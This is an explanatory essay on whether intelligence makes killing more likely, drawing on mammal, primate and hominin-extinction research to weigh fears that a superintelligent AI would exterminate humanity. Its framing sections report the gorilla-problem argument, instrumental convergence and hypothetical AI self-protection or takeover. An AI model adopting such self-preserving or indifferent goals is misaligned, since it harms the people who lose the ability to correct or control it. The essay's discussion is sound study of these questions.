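# Whether intelligence leads to needless killing, and whether a superintelligence would exterminate out of self-interest as humans have

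## The two questions and the terms they need

People in AI safety, the field that studies how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it, disagree about how intelligence relates to killing. Humans are the most intelligent animals on Earth and have wiped out many other species, so some people expect a machine more intelligent than humans to wipe out humanity. Others reply that human destructiveness comes from evolved drives, which a machine need not have. Still others think a machine could kill everyone without anything like those drives.

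AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (existential risk) describes the argument that humans control the fate of other animals, and have driven some of them extinct, mainly because humans have superior cognitive abilities. If another "species" with better abilities came along, humans would lose control of the future, and according to the argument, AI will be that species. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem because, as Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* explains, gorillas are at the mercy of people despite being stronger. *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, from PauseAI, a group that campaigns against the technology, adds that people do not hate the animals whose habitats they destroy but just want the land for something else.

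The everyday argument is that the cleverest species has killed the most, so a cleverer machine will kill us. This combines two questions. The first is whether intelligence itself makes killing more likely, and the evidence on that comes from animals, people and societies. The second is whether a superintelligent machine would have the motives that lead humans to exterminate, which depends on where those motives come from. The two questions can have different answers. Intelligence might have no bearing on killing, while a particular machine still acquired human motives from its makers. Or intelligence might have made humans deadlier, but only by serving motives that a machine would lack.

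Extermination is the killing of a whole group or species. It is self-interested when the killer does it for its own survival, wealth, status or kin, rather than out of obedience, principle or indifference to whether the victims live. In *Notes on Exterminism, the Last Stage of Civilization*, the historian E. P. Thompson (1980) introduced the word "exterminism" for the characteristics of a society's economy, politics and ideology that push it towards exterminating multitudes. His example was the nuclear arms race, and he said explicitly that he did not mean an intention in the minds of leaders. Applied to a single agent such as a machine, the word has to refer more narrowly to a policy or disposition of killing whole groups.

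### Intelligence, superintelligence and goals

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and concluded that most share the idea of an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This is the sense of "intelligence" that matters for comparing animals, people and machines. It doesn't specify which goals an agent has, but the agent must have some for anyone to observe its intelligence.

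Studies measure something narrower than intelligence. An IQ score compares a person with a group of other people. Legg and Hutter point out that this makes it a poor measure for machines, which may differ from one another by orders of magnitude. Tests on animals are even harder to interpret. Rats learn some relationships far more easily by smell than by other senses, so a tester who relies on sight will underrate them. If success were measured by number of offspring, bacteria might rank as the most intelligent life on Earth. When a study links violence to brain size, IQ or years of schooling, it takes a further argument to conclude that violence is linked to intelligence.

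The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, defines it as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Arbital, an online reference work on AI, adds a qualification for tasks that leave no room for improvement. For example, a superintelligence could not beat a careful human at tic-tac-toe, but it would play perfectly. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, whose "ultraintelligent machine" would far surpass the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Neither Good's definition nor the *Statement*'s includes malice or ambition.

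An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) describes final goals as an agent's *raison d'être*, to which it tailors everything else it does. Either kind of goal can produce the same behaviour. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observes in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that humans seem to value their own survival partly for its own sake, whereas engineers could build a machine that places no final value on surviving. That machine might still protect itself to finish its task. Bostrom also warns against attributing human passions to such a machine, whose only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on a beach.

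### Capacity and propensity

An agent's capacity is how much it is able to destroy, and its propensity is how inclined it is to do so. Researchers who test AI systems make a similar distinction. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) pushed six families of language models towards or away from particular tendencies, including risk aversion and a readiness to answer questions beyond their knowledge. They predicted the models' behaviour better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone. None of the tendencies concerned violence, so the experiment supports the distinction but does not measure how violent the models are.

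For killing, the simplest way to combine the two is to multiply:

killings = opportunities to kill × share of opportunities taken

Suppose an agent has 100 opportunities to kill in a year and takes 20 of them, a propensity of 20 per cent. It then becomes much more intelligent, and in a later year it takes 100 of 10,000 opportunities. Its propensity has fallen by a factor of 20, to 1 per cent, but its reach has grown by a factor of 100, so it kills five times as many victims. It is correct to say both that the agent has become more dangerous, because it kills more, and that it has become gentler, because it spares more of those it could kill. The number of deaths rises whenever reach grows by a larger factor than propensity falls.

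A low propensity to kill offers little reassurance when a machine could kill everyone. If it had a single opportunity to kill all eight billion people, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking it, the expected toll would be eight million deaths, even though almost certainly nobody would die.

Under Legg and Hutter's definition, more intelligence almost automatically brings more capacity, because an agent that is better at achieving goals is better at achieving any destructive goals it has. The definition does not imply greater propensity. Capacity also depends on the agent's setting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the setting as a separate condition for losing control of an AI system, because humans must first deploy the system somewhere it has, or can gain, the access and opportunity to do harm.

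### What makes a killing needless

People call a killing needless for at least three reasons. It may have been useless, meaning it served none of the killer's goals; easily avoidable, meaning the killer could have got what it wanted almost as easily without killing; or done for a purpose that was trivial compared with the life it took. Whether a killing was useless or easily avoidable depends on the killer's own goals, so an observer can in principle establish either as a fact. Calling the purpose trivial is a moral judgment that a killer who prized the purpose would not accept. The first two senses are the ones to use when asking whether intelligence leads to needless killing.

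A fox that gets into a henhouse often kills every bird. Wildlife Online's *Do foxes kill for fun?* attributes this to the hens being unable to escape. In the open, the rest of the flock would flee after the first kill, but trapped hens keep flapping around the fox and triggering further attacks. In some cases where the other birds stayed calm on their shelves, the fox took just one. Foxes also bury surplus food, and several owners who left the carcasses out found that a fox had removed them all within a few nights. *Fishing behavior in the red fox* (Tobajas and Díaz‐Ruiz, 2022) describes a male in Spain that caught ten carp in about an hour and a half and ate almost nothing. A female, probably its mate, then carried one of the fish away.

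So the slaughter is often useful, but not always. Over three years in the early 1960s, foxes at the Ravenglass reserve in Cumbria killed nearly 1,500 adult gulls and abandoned them. Those deaths were useless to the foxes, but it is less clear whether the foxes could have avoided the killing without much loss to themselves. The biologist Niko Tinbergen suggested that a fox may succeed as a hunter only if it kills at every chance. In that case, the habit benefits the fox even when a particular kill is wasted. The habit doesn't require much intelligence either, since *Effects of prey density, temperature and predator diversity on nonconsumptive predator-driven mortality* cites surplus killing in damselfly larvae and water bugs.

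The trophy hunter looks like a purer case of waste. *Trophy hunters pay more to target larger-bodied carnivores* reports that professionally guided hunters frequently pursue animals they don't intend to eat. In *Why men trophy hunt*, Darimont, Codding and Hawkes (2017) hypothesize that men use expensive, inedible kills to show rivals and allies that they can bear the cost. Among the Meriam people of Australia, men who succeed at hunting turtles at sea marry earlier and have more surviving children. No comparable figures exist for modern trophy hunters, but if the hypothesis holds for them too, their killing serves the goal of gaining status. It is still arguably avoidable, since an expensive car sends much the same message, and a critic would call the goal trivial.

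The builder and the anthill are a stock example in debates about AI. Stephen Hawking, answering readers' questions in a session that the Future of Life Institute reproduced, imagined someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who finds an anthill in the area to be flooded. That person doesn't hate ants, but Hawking concludes "too bad for the ants". The physicist Max Tegmark, in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, contrasts building the same dam with stamping on an ant for kicks. The ants' deaths are a by-product of the dam and don't themselves benefit the builder, but green energy for a region is not a trivial purpose. Whether the killing was needless therefore depends on what the builder would have had to give up to spare the ants.

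How easily a killing could have been avoided also affects what it reveals about the killer. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe an AI system that likes red and has to pick the fuller of two pots. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, the slightest liking for red is enough to make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong liking will. A regard for life works in much the same way. A builder who cares a little about ants will move a fence by a metre to spare them but will not move a dam. An indifferent builder will move neither, because ants' lives count for nothing in the decision. The two builders act differently only in the case of the fence, so easily avoidable killings are the ones to examine for evidence of propensity.

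### Three correlations and a sample of one

"Intelligence and killing go together" can mean that more intelligent species kill more. It can also mean that within a species, such as our own, the more intelligent individuals kill more, or that a population kills more as it grows more intelligent. None of these claims implies another. Similarly, fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, yet almost anyone who speeds up makes more.

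Each comparison can also mislead in its own way. A more intelligent species may also differ from others in its diet, size and group life. A more intelligent person may have had richer parents and longer schooling. Over human history, nearly everything has risen together. Torres (2010), in *If Only We Were Smarter!*, argues from a historical correlation between intelligence and destruction, citing the larger skulls and stone tools of early humans, the loss of the large Ice Age mammals, today's extinctions and the twentieth century's rising IQ scores. But population, trade and written knowledge grew over much of the same period, so any of them would correlate with the destruction too.

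It is also unclear whose intelligence is meant, a single person's or a whole society's. In a passage that a reader quotes in the comments on the forum essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, the writer David Chapman says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that their power then grew through accumulated culture, apparently without any increase in innate intelligence. A single person's ability barely changed while destruction soared, but the ability of a whole society, with its tools and libraries, soared as well.

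A glaring weakness of the comparison across species is that only one species has human-level intelligence. The forum essay, whose author disclaims any expertise, compares other animals of unequal intelligence and finds no sign that the cleverer ones take over. Chimpanzees live alongside lions and leopards, do not remake the landscape to suit themselves, and quite often get killed. AI Impacts lists a similar objection, that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not dominated them in any obvious sense. Humans may have crossed some threshold that no other animal has reached, perhaps in passing knowledge down the generations. It is unknown whether there is another threshold above humans for machines to cross.

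Humans are only one case, so we cannot tell which of their features led them to exterminate other species. They are highly intelligent, but they also have language and hands, and they descend from primates that were often violent. The human record shows that a highly intelligent species can exterminate others, but not how often such species would. This is a problem for optimists as much as pessimists, since nobody can point to a second species of equal intelligence that did not exterminate others.

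### Three positions

Torres argues that intelligence tends to destroy. Each gain in human ability has increased what people can do to their surroundings, and Torres judges the potential for a global catastrophe, "through error or terror", to be greater now than at any time in the past 3.5 billion years. But Torres mostly correlates intelligence with the capability to destroy, and that correlation could hold even if people had become kinder over the same period.

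The opposite view is that intelligence tends to civilise. Torres criticises a remark by Bostrom and Anders Sandberg that society's pressing problems "would be more readily solved if its members were smarter, wiser, or more creative", but that remark is about solving problems, and the civilising view needs a stronger claim. The best argument for it is that intelligent agents see further ahead, find bargains that leave both sides better off than a fight would, and understand more of what a victim goes through. These are claims about propensity, so they do not strictly contradict Torres. Both views would be true of the invented agent that took 1 per cent of its opportunities and killed five times as many.

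The remaining position is that intelligence is neutral and an agent's behavior depends on its goals. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that intelligence helps an animal reach its goals but, like horns, does not create a drive to dominate. They suggest that if humans had descended from elephants, people might associate intelligence with cooperation instead. Bostrom holds a general version of this position, the orthogonality thesis, according to which more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

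Yet Bostrom and the two scientists draw opposite conclusions from it. Zador and LeCun infer that AI, which never had to evolve a survival instinct, is unlikely to turn on people. Human Progress agrees and compares AI developers to dog breeders, who select for friendliness, but concedes that someone could deliberately build an aggressive machine. Bostrom thinks machines with very different final goals would tend to seek some of the same means, including survival. He calls this claim instrumental convergence. The two sides disagree about whether killing people requires a human-like motive or only a goal that people happen to obstruct.

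## Killing among other animals, and whether cleverer species do more of it

If intelligence made animals deadlier, cleverer species would kill more often, even after allowing for differences in diet, ancestry and group living. Three large surveys of killing among mammals did not test this, because none included a measure of intelligence. They do show which animals kill their own kind and under what conditions, and narrower studies of brain size and of the great apes provide some of the missing evidence.

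### Which mammals kill their own kind

Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016), in *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, compiled causes of death for 1,024 species of mammal and calculated what share of each species' deaths were caused by its own members. They counted infanticide, cannibalism and fights between groups. Almost 40 per cent of the species killed their own kind at least sometimes, but on average such killings made up about 0.3 per cent of deaths.

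Closely related species had similar levels of killing, so Gómez and colleagues could estimate the level for one species from its relatives. They estimated that killing would account for 2 per cent of human deaths, roughly seven times the mammalian average and close to the 2.3 per cent they inferred for the earliest primates. The 2 per cent is a prediction from our position on the family tree, not a count of people killed.

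Mammals with large brains vary in how often they kill one another. Primates, whose brains are large for their bodies, do it a lot. It is uncommon among whales and dolphins, which also have large brains, although biologists see little of what happens underwater. Gómez told Pacific Standard, in *The Nature of Human Violence*, that rhinos, ground squirrels, marmots and horses all had high levels of such killing. Meerkats had the highest level of any mammal in the survey. According to Live Science's *Do Animals Murder Each Other?*, other meerkats cause about 20 per cent of meerkat deaths, partly because dominant females routinely kill their subordinates' pups.

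Shared ancestry also makes the primates weaker evidence than they seem. If dozens of primate species inherited both a big brain and a tendency to violence from one ancestor, they are closer to a single data point, which could be a coincidence, than to dozens of independent ones.

The anthropologist Richard Wrangham had a different objection to the survey. In Wanjek's *Primates, Including Humans, Are the Most Violent Animals*, he says that humans are among the few species that kill adults at a very high rate, and that the survey should not make them look ordinary. Most mammals killed by their own species are infants, who can't fight back, so a total that combines infants and adults can rank meerkats far above a species whose adults kill one another.

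*Killing conspecific adults in mammals* (Gómez, Verdú and González-Megías, 2021) reports adulticide, the killing of an adult by a member of its own species, in 352 species, about a quarter of those it covered. Males killed adults in 320 species and females in 133. Males did so in 61 per cent of the species in which they are clearly larger than females, against 44 per cent of the others, and more often in species whose males have weapons, such as antlers, for fighting each other. Killing by females was associated with infanticide, probably because mothers kill to defend their young. Competition for mates and the protection of offspring explain these patterns fairly well, and neither requires much intelligence.

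Many of these deaths may have resulted from fights that went too far. Gómez and colleagues found records of deliberate adulticide in only 47 species: 24 rodents, 13 primates and 10 carnivores. Rodents are likely to make up more of any such list because they have more species than any other group of mammals, as d'Isa, Bebas and colleagues (2026) note in *Killing behaviors in rodents*. Even so, animals evidently don't need a primate's brain to kill rivals on purpose.

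### Quarrels, killings and brain size

*Origins of violence* (Majolo, Wakes and Ruta, 2026) tested whether killing is an extreme form of ordinary aggression, in which case the most quarrelsome species would also be the most lethal. It covered 100 kinds of wild, group-living primate, including humans, and combined published field studies with observations from 39 researchers. Adults had killed adults of another group in 22 per cent of these primates and adults of their own group in 19 per cent, while infanticide had occurred in 65 per cent.

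Primate species that did one kind of killing tended to do the others. The correlation between killing adults inside and outside the group was about 0.5, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. Mild aggression, such as chasing, hitting or bites that aren't life-threatening, was only weakly related to any kind of killing. Majolo and colleagues lacked data on how often killings happen, so a species with a single known case counts the same as one that kills every year. They accounted for group size, diet, territoriality, the ratio of males to females and the difference in size between the sexes, but did not test brain size.

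Cowl and Shultz (2017), in *Large brains and groups associated with high rates of agonism in primates*, tested whether larger-brained primates have more conflict, though not whether they kill more. "Agonism" covers threats, fights, submission and pushing another animal out of its place. Cowl and Shultz collected rates of agonism between females in 45 wild populations of 23 species and compared them with total brain volume and the relative size of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Both measures correlate with primates' performance in laboratory tests. Females in larger-brained species had more conflicts, and brain volume alone accounted for about a third of the variation. The relationship held after allowing for group size.

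The result changes when conflict is counted per pair of animals. Brain size did not predict how often any two females clashed, and in larger groups each pair clashed less. Suppose a female has 9 companions and quarrels with each of them once every ten hours, which makes 0.9 quarrels an hour. With 39 companions and half as many quarrels with each, she would have almost two an hour. She would quarrel more overall despite being more tolerant of each companion. As with capacity and propensity, the increase in opportunities outweighs the fall in the share taken.

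It is also unclear whether larger brains lead to conflict or result from it. In the University of Manchester's *Bigger brains help social primates to make up after a fight*, Cowl suggests that competition in large groups led to larger brains, which would make them a response to conflict. A rival study, described by one of its researchers in TheScienceBreaker's *Food for thought recipe for bigger brains*, found that diet predicts primate brain size and social life does not. In that case, brain size and conflict might go together because both depend on food. Either way, the link between them is hard to extend to killing, because Majolo and colleagues found that how often primates squabble is a poor predictor of whether they kill.

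### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees and bonobos are each other's closest living relatives and have roughly similar intelligence, so a large difference in how often they kill must have a cause other than intelligence. Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014), in *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies*, pooled five decades of fieldwork on 18 chimpanzee communities and 4 bonobo communities. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees (58 observed, 41 inferred from good evidence and 53 suspected) and one suspected killing by bonobos.

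Researchers had watched the chimpanzees for longer, a combined 426 years against 92 for the bonobos. But if bonobo communities had killed at the chimpanzee rate, there would have been about 33 killings in those 92 years. The comparison is rough because communities vary in size. Eastern chimpanzees killed significantly more often than bonobos, but the difference between western chimpanzees and bonobos was small enough to be due to chance. Among chimpanzee communities, killings rose with the number of adult males and with population density. Feeding by humans and habitat disturbance, which some anthropologists had blamed for the violence, made no detectable difference.

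The community with the highest rate was Ngogo in Uganda, which has since split in two. 404 Media's *World's Largest Group of Chimps Waging Deadly 'Civil War,' Scientists Discover* reports that the conflict between the halves has killed at least 7 adults and 17 infants. Fighting was still going on in April 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Animals in combat mode* (2026). Dunn's *What can a chimpanzee civil war teach us about ourselves?* (2026) reports that John Mitani, a primatologist who has studied these chimpanzees since 1995, disagrees with those who liken the killings to human conflict. Many of the killers and victims had once belonged to the same group, and the split changed who counted as an outsider without making any of them cleverer.

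Bonobos are more aggressive than their reputation suggests. In *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,243 acts of aggression in 22 zoo groups and found no overall difference between the species, though the statistical support for this was modest. They also cite a field study in which male bonobos were about three times as aggressive as male chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania. Zoo groups have no neighbours to raid, so the zoo figures are not evidence about killing between communities. But the results fit the finding that everyday aggression and killing are largely separate.

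In August 2024, researchers in the Democratic Republic of Congo saw a bonobo infant die after an attack by another community, the first such death on record. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, 2026) describes how four females and a male chased and attacked a mother from a neighbouring community. Shortly afterwards, a juvenile from the attackers' community was carrying her 52-day-old daughter. The juvenile's brother handled the infant roughly and dropped her, and the siblings' mother then carried her and appeared to try to nurse her. The infant died the next day. No bonobo had attacked her directly, and Gareta García and colleagues regard her death as a by-product of the assault on her mother.

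### Dominance in clever animals

Orangutans and elephants are also highly intelligent. Orangutans almost never kill one another, according to *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas* (Southern, Deschner and Pika, 2021), a paper mainly about chimpanzees. But orangutans spend much of their lives alone, and an animal without allies can seldom overpower a rival safely. They may kill so rarely because they lack the opportunity as much as because they have a mild temperament.

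Elephants live in close families led by older females, and they neither hunt nor raid their neighbours. They only partly fit Zador and LeCun's picture of a clever, cooperative animal, since they kill hundreds of people a year. Bulls also sometimes fight to the death during musth, a periodic state in which their testosterone rises steeply. Musth doesn't make bulls cleverer, so intelligence can't explain why they become more violent.

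Some people conclude that the urge to dominate depends more on social structure and hormones than on intelligence. The evidence for social structure is good. Male chimpanzees use force to dominate females, whereas female bonobos band together, and *Drivers of female power in bonobos* reports that 85 per cent of their coalitions' victims were male. Bryon and colleagues also found that female bonobos were more aggressive towards males than female chimpanzees were. The two species have similar brains but differ in which sex dominates, depending on who forms alliances with whom.

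The evidence for hormones is patchier. Musth is a clear case, but *Oxytocin activity is not linked to out-group prosociality in wild bonobos* reports no connection between oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, and bonobos' friendliness to outsiders. Intelligence also has some bearing on dominance, because keeping an alliance together presumably takes some skill. It seems to affect how well an animal pursues rank more than how much the animal wants it.

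### Killing that needs little intelligence

Surplus killing is when a predator kills more than it eats, as a fox does in a henhouse. Moving prey triggers the fox's attacks whether or not it is hungry, so it can kill more than it needs without any idea of how much food is enough. If anything, a predator that could count its kills and foresee its next few meals would have a reason to stop.

Organised killing doesn't require clever individuals either. Conflict between groups of the same species occurs "from primates to ants" (Morris-Drake, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022, *Variation between species, populations, groups and individuals in the fitness consequences*). Ants of many species fight neighbouring colonies, sometimes in great numbers. A worker recognises nestmates by smell and may attack an ant that smells unfamiliar. No ant needs a plan, because the battle results from thousands of ants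 following similar rules.

Whether animals fight to the death may depend more on what they have to lose than on how intelligent they are. Gómez and colleagues describe models from evolutionary game theory in which fatal fighting evolves when losing a contest would deprive an animal of most of its future offspring. Mammals live long and mate repeatedly, so they usually do better by backing down and trying again later. The models therefore predict that mammals will fight less severely than many other animals. A typical worker ant, by contrast, has no offspring of its own to lose, and its death does the colony little harm.

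### Planned attacks

The best case for a link between intelligence and killing comes from animals that work together to attack a smaller group. In the killings between chimpanzee communities for which Wilson and colleagues had full numbers, attackers typically outnumbered defenders eight to one. Most attackers were males, which patrol the edge of their range, or beyond it, for signs of neighbours. A chimpanzee that attacked a healthy adult alone would risk serious injury, but it risks very little when its side has such an advantage in numbers. Majolo and colleagues argue that killing adults benefits from demanding mental work, including cooperating and planning where to attack and how many attackers to bring.

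Chimpanzees can use the same methods against other species. In Loango National Park in Gabon, Southern and colleagues watched nine peaceful meetings between chimpanzees and gorillas from 2014 to 2018. Twice, the two species fed in the same fruit trees. In 2019, parties of 27 chimpanzees twice clashed with small gorilla groups, and a gorilla infant died each time. In the first clash, about nine males and at least one female surrounded the silverback, the gorillas' dominant male, and hit him repeatedly until he retreated. In the second, the silverback fled early on, and male chimpanzees then chased a mother gorilla through the trees.

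The first attack came at the end of a patrol and the second at the start of what seemed to be one, so the chimpanzees may have treated the gorillas much like hostile neighbours. They may also have been hunting or removing competitors for food. A female ate most of the second infant, but the observers saw no sign that any chimpanzee ate the first, whose body an adolescent held and played with. Killing the first infant could still have benefited the chimpanzees if it drove gorillas away from their food.

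None of this shows that planning is necessary. A rule as simple as "attack when there are many of us and one of them" would produce lopsided fights, and wolves also kill members of rival packs. Majolo and colleagues think that most killing of adults among other primates, except perhaps chimpanzees, is unplanned and happens when an animal strays from its group and runs into several opponents. Foresight lets an animal go looking for such an opportunity, which increases its capacity to kill.

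An animal with this ability won't necessarily want to use it for killing. Bonobos form coalitions too, and theirs are usually far less destructive. *Drivers of female power in bonobos* mentions 57 attacks by female coalitions on males in two communities between 2016 and 2018. At most two of these attacks appear to have caused injuries.

### Hot and cold aggression

Wrangham divides aggression into two kinds, which help to explain how humans can be both calmer than chimpanzees and very dangerous. Reactive aggression is impulsive, like a punch in a quarrel, while proactive aggression is planned, like an ambush or an execution. Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, says that people fight within their own groups 100 to 1,000 times less often than wild chimpanzees or bonobos do. But death rates from conflict between groups are of the same order of magnitude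 in chimpanzees and mobile hunter-gatherers. By this account, humans have unusually little reactive aggression but have kept their proactive aggression.

Wrangham proposes that humans lost their hot temper by domesticating themselves. When breeders selected silver foxes purely for docility, the foxes also developed physical traits common in domestic animals. Human fossils from about 300,000 years ago onward show some similar traits, including shorter faces and smaller teeth than earlier human species had. Wrangham infers that evolution had begun to select against reactively aggressive people by then.

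But a violent male who bullies his way to food and mates should leave more offspring, so something must have stopped him. Wrangham reviews nine explanations and favors language. Once weaker men could plan together in private, they could kill a tyrant at little risk to themselves, and over many generations such executions would have removed the most hot-tempered men. Larger-brained species do have stronger self-control, but that doesn't explain why a bully who didn't control himself would have failed to reproduce. Nor does a female preference for gentler mates, which a male strong enough to coerce females could have ignored. If Wrangham is right, language made planned killing easier and everyday life more peaceful.

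The hypothesis has several weak points, some of which Wrangham acknowledges. Domestic animals tend to have smaller brains than their wild ancestors, but human skulls did not shrink until the end of the last Ice Age, and researchers dispute what that shrinkage means. Nobody knows when language became good enough for people to conspire, and the societies in which the executions supposedly took place no longer exist.

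Wrangham and others think that bonobos, like humans, domesticated themselves, after females became able to resist aggressive males. The zoo comparison by Bryon and colleagues counts against the idea that this made bonobos less aggressive overall, though it fits a shift in power from males to females. The self-domestication hypothesis also covers only reactive aggression. Wrangham describes its relationship to proactive aggression as unknown, so humans could have become much less hot-tempered without becoming any less willing to carry out planned killings.

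## Extinctions caused by humans, and what intelligence contributed

One species can wipe out another without fighting it, so fights between animals of the same species are a poor guide to extinction. The fossil record offers a more direct test. Over the past four million years, the brains of hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) roughly tripled in size. If intelligence makes a lineage deadlier to other species, extinctions should have risen as brains grew.

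### Hominin brains and African carnivores

Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues (2020), in *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa*, looked for this pattern in 279 fossil finds from 88 carnivore species, only 9 of which still live in the region. They divided the species at a body mass of 21 kg. Carnivores below that weight mostly eat many small animals, while larger ones depend on occasionally killing big prey, which a rival can steal or catch first.

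They then compared models of the extinction rate, the expected number of extinctions per lineage per million years. In each model the rate depended on one possible cause: temperature, rainfall, water deficit, forest cover or average hominin brain volume. Other models let the rate jump at certain dates without assuming any cause. Including these made the test harder for each possible cause, since a model based on almost anything that grows over time will outperform one with a constant extinction rate.

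For small carnivores, a constant extinction rate fitted the fossils as well as any other model. For large carnivores, the rate rose steeply, and the model based on brain volume and the one based on forest cover fitted best. Models based on climate did poorly. But forests shrank as brains grew, and the two trends match so closely (R² = 0.87, so either accounts for 87 per cent of the variation in the other) that we can't tell from the fossils alone which one mattered.

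Faurby and colleagues therefore divided a map of present-day Africa into squares of about 9,000 square kilometres and looked for what predicts the share of carnivore species that are large. The share was lower where humans had changed the land more and where more rain fell. Forest cover had a small effect, negative under one statistical method and positive under the other. If these relationships also held in the past, changes in climate and forest should have left the share almost constant, but in the fossil record it fell steadily. In North America, where forests also shrank, the share of large species rose from 34–37 per cent before the Ice Ages to 42–43 per cent during them.

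This is good evidence against forest loss as the cause, provided that carnivores responded to their surroundings millions of years ago much as they do now. It is weaker evidence that larger brains were the cause. The human footprint on today's map is made up of things like farms, roads and towns, so the map shows only that modern people displace large carnivores, which was already known. Brain volume could also be a proxy for population, since Faurby and colleagues suggest that cleverer hominins could eat a wider range of foods and so live at higher densities. In that case, the damage may have come as much from the number of hominins as from what each one could do.

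It is also uncertain how a small-brained hominin could have harmed a sabre-toothed cat. Faurby and colleagues propose that early hominins drove carnivores off their kills, perhaps with thorny branches, which takes less skill than hunting. The link with brain size seemed to hold for the whole four million years, including before stone tools appeared about 3.3 million years ago, though the statistical support for this was only moderate.

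*Early Pleistocene faunivorous hominins were not kleptoparasitic* (Domínguez-Rodrigo, Baquedano and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea that hominins stole carnivores' kills, using three 1.84-million-year-old sites in Tanzania's Olduvai Gorge. The study compared cut marks on the fossil bones with marks people made experimentally by butchering either whole carcasses or the remains of lion kills. Most of the algorithms classified the fossil marks as coming from whole carcasses, so hominins there probably reached the meat first. This is evidence against theft at that date but not against competition, since hominins who hunted the same prey would also have left large carnivores with less to eat. What hominins did in the preceding two million years remains an open question.

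The history of the largest plant-eaters is evidence against an early hominin effect. Faith, Rowan and colleagues (2018), in *Plio-Pleistocene decline of African megaherbivores*, found that these animals, usually defined as herbivores weighing a tonne or more, began a steady decline in eastern Africa about 4.6 million years ago. That was long before any hominin could have hunted them, and the spread of grassland is enough to explain the decline. In Arizona State University's *Human ancestors not to blame for extinctions of early giant African mammals* (2018), Rowan adds that if hominins had been responsible, the decline should have come in steps matching milestones in human evolution.

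The ecologist Chris Johnson, in Cosmos' *Ancient African extinctions*, finds this result convincing but thinks researchers should look for early hominin impacts among carnivores. Faurby and colleagues did study carnivores, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. But Faith, Rowan and colleagues (2020), in *The uncertain case for human-driven extinctions prior to Homo sapiens*, reject the carnivore claim too and see "no compelling empirical evidence" that early hominins reduced Africa's animal diversity. Extinctions account for only part of the carnivores' decline. Werdelin and Lewis (2013), in *Temporal Change in Functional Richness and Evenness*, report that new carnivore species also began to appear much less often. The link between hominin brains and extinction is plausible for large carnivores in one region, but nobody has established it.

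### The loss of the giant mammals

According to Our World in Data's *Did humans cause the Quaternary megafauna extinction?* (2022), hundreds of the largest mammals died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, and humans were probably the key driver. These mammals included mammoths, mastodons and giant ground sloths.

Researchers still disagree about how much people and climate each contributed to the megafauna extinctions. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025) reviews 360 papers, of which 23 per cent give humans as the main cause, 23 per cent climate and 20 per cent both. A third name no main cause. In ecology journals, 36 per cent of papers give humans as the main cause and 17 per cent climate, while in Quaternary science, the study of the past 2.6 million years, 31 per cent give climate and 15 per cent humans. Support for climate has fallen from 44 per cent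 of papers in 2010–2014 to 28 per cent recently, while mixed explanations have risen from 19 to 35 per cent. *Coupled climate-human drivers of Late Quaternary megafaunal decline* (Venugopal, Timmermann and colleagues, 2026) is one paper that treats the two causes together.

The timing of the extinctions is more helpful in identifying their cause than a count of papers. The forum post *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* points out that animals in the Americas had survived many similar climate changes before people arrived. Many researchers date the Australian extinctions to between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago, when people were spreading across the continent and the end of the Ice Age was still tens of thousands of years away. Others reply that some Australian species disappeared well before then and that some survived alongside people for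 tens of thousands of years. Almost all studies of extinctions on islands that people reached more recently attribute them to humans.

Hunters could have caused these losses by killing only a small share of the animals each year, because large mammals breed slowly. Suppose a population of 1,000 can grow by 2 per cent a year and hunters kill 4 per cent. It will shrink to ten animals in about 230 years, too gradually for any one hunter to see much change. The hunters also wouldn't have understood that they were causing an extinction. It was only in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries that naturalists began to accept that a species could disappear completely, when Georges Cuvier used mammoth fossils to prove it.

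Even if people killed off the giants, their intelligence may not have been decisive. San Diego State University's *Island Extinctions in the Pleistocene?* (2021) reports that the arrival of humans on islands during the Pleistocene, the epoch of the Ice Ages, had minimal effects on biodiversity. But Polynesians settled New Zealand in about the thirteenth century and wiped out the moa, a group of giant flightless birds, within roughly two hundred years. Some of the earlier islanders belonged to our own species and were presumably just as intelligent, but the Polynesians had better boats and tools, and they brought dogs and rats.

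Africa lost fewer of its large animals than other continents did, although people had lived there longest. The forum post suggests that African animals evolved alongside humans and learned to cope with them, and expresses the hope that people might adapt to AI in the same way. But those animals had hundreds of thousands of years to adjust to hunters who improved slowly. If machines overtook people within a few years, humans would be in a position closer to that of the moa, which were hunted to extinction soon after people settled New Zealand.

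A commenter on the post adds that humans outlasted every other large-brained ape that walked on two legs. But Neanderthals had brains at least as big as ours, so brain size can't explain why they disappeared and we didn't.

### Extinction with and without intent

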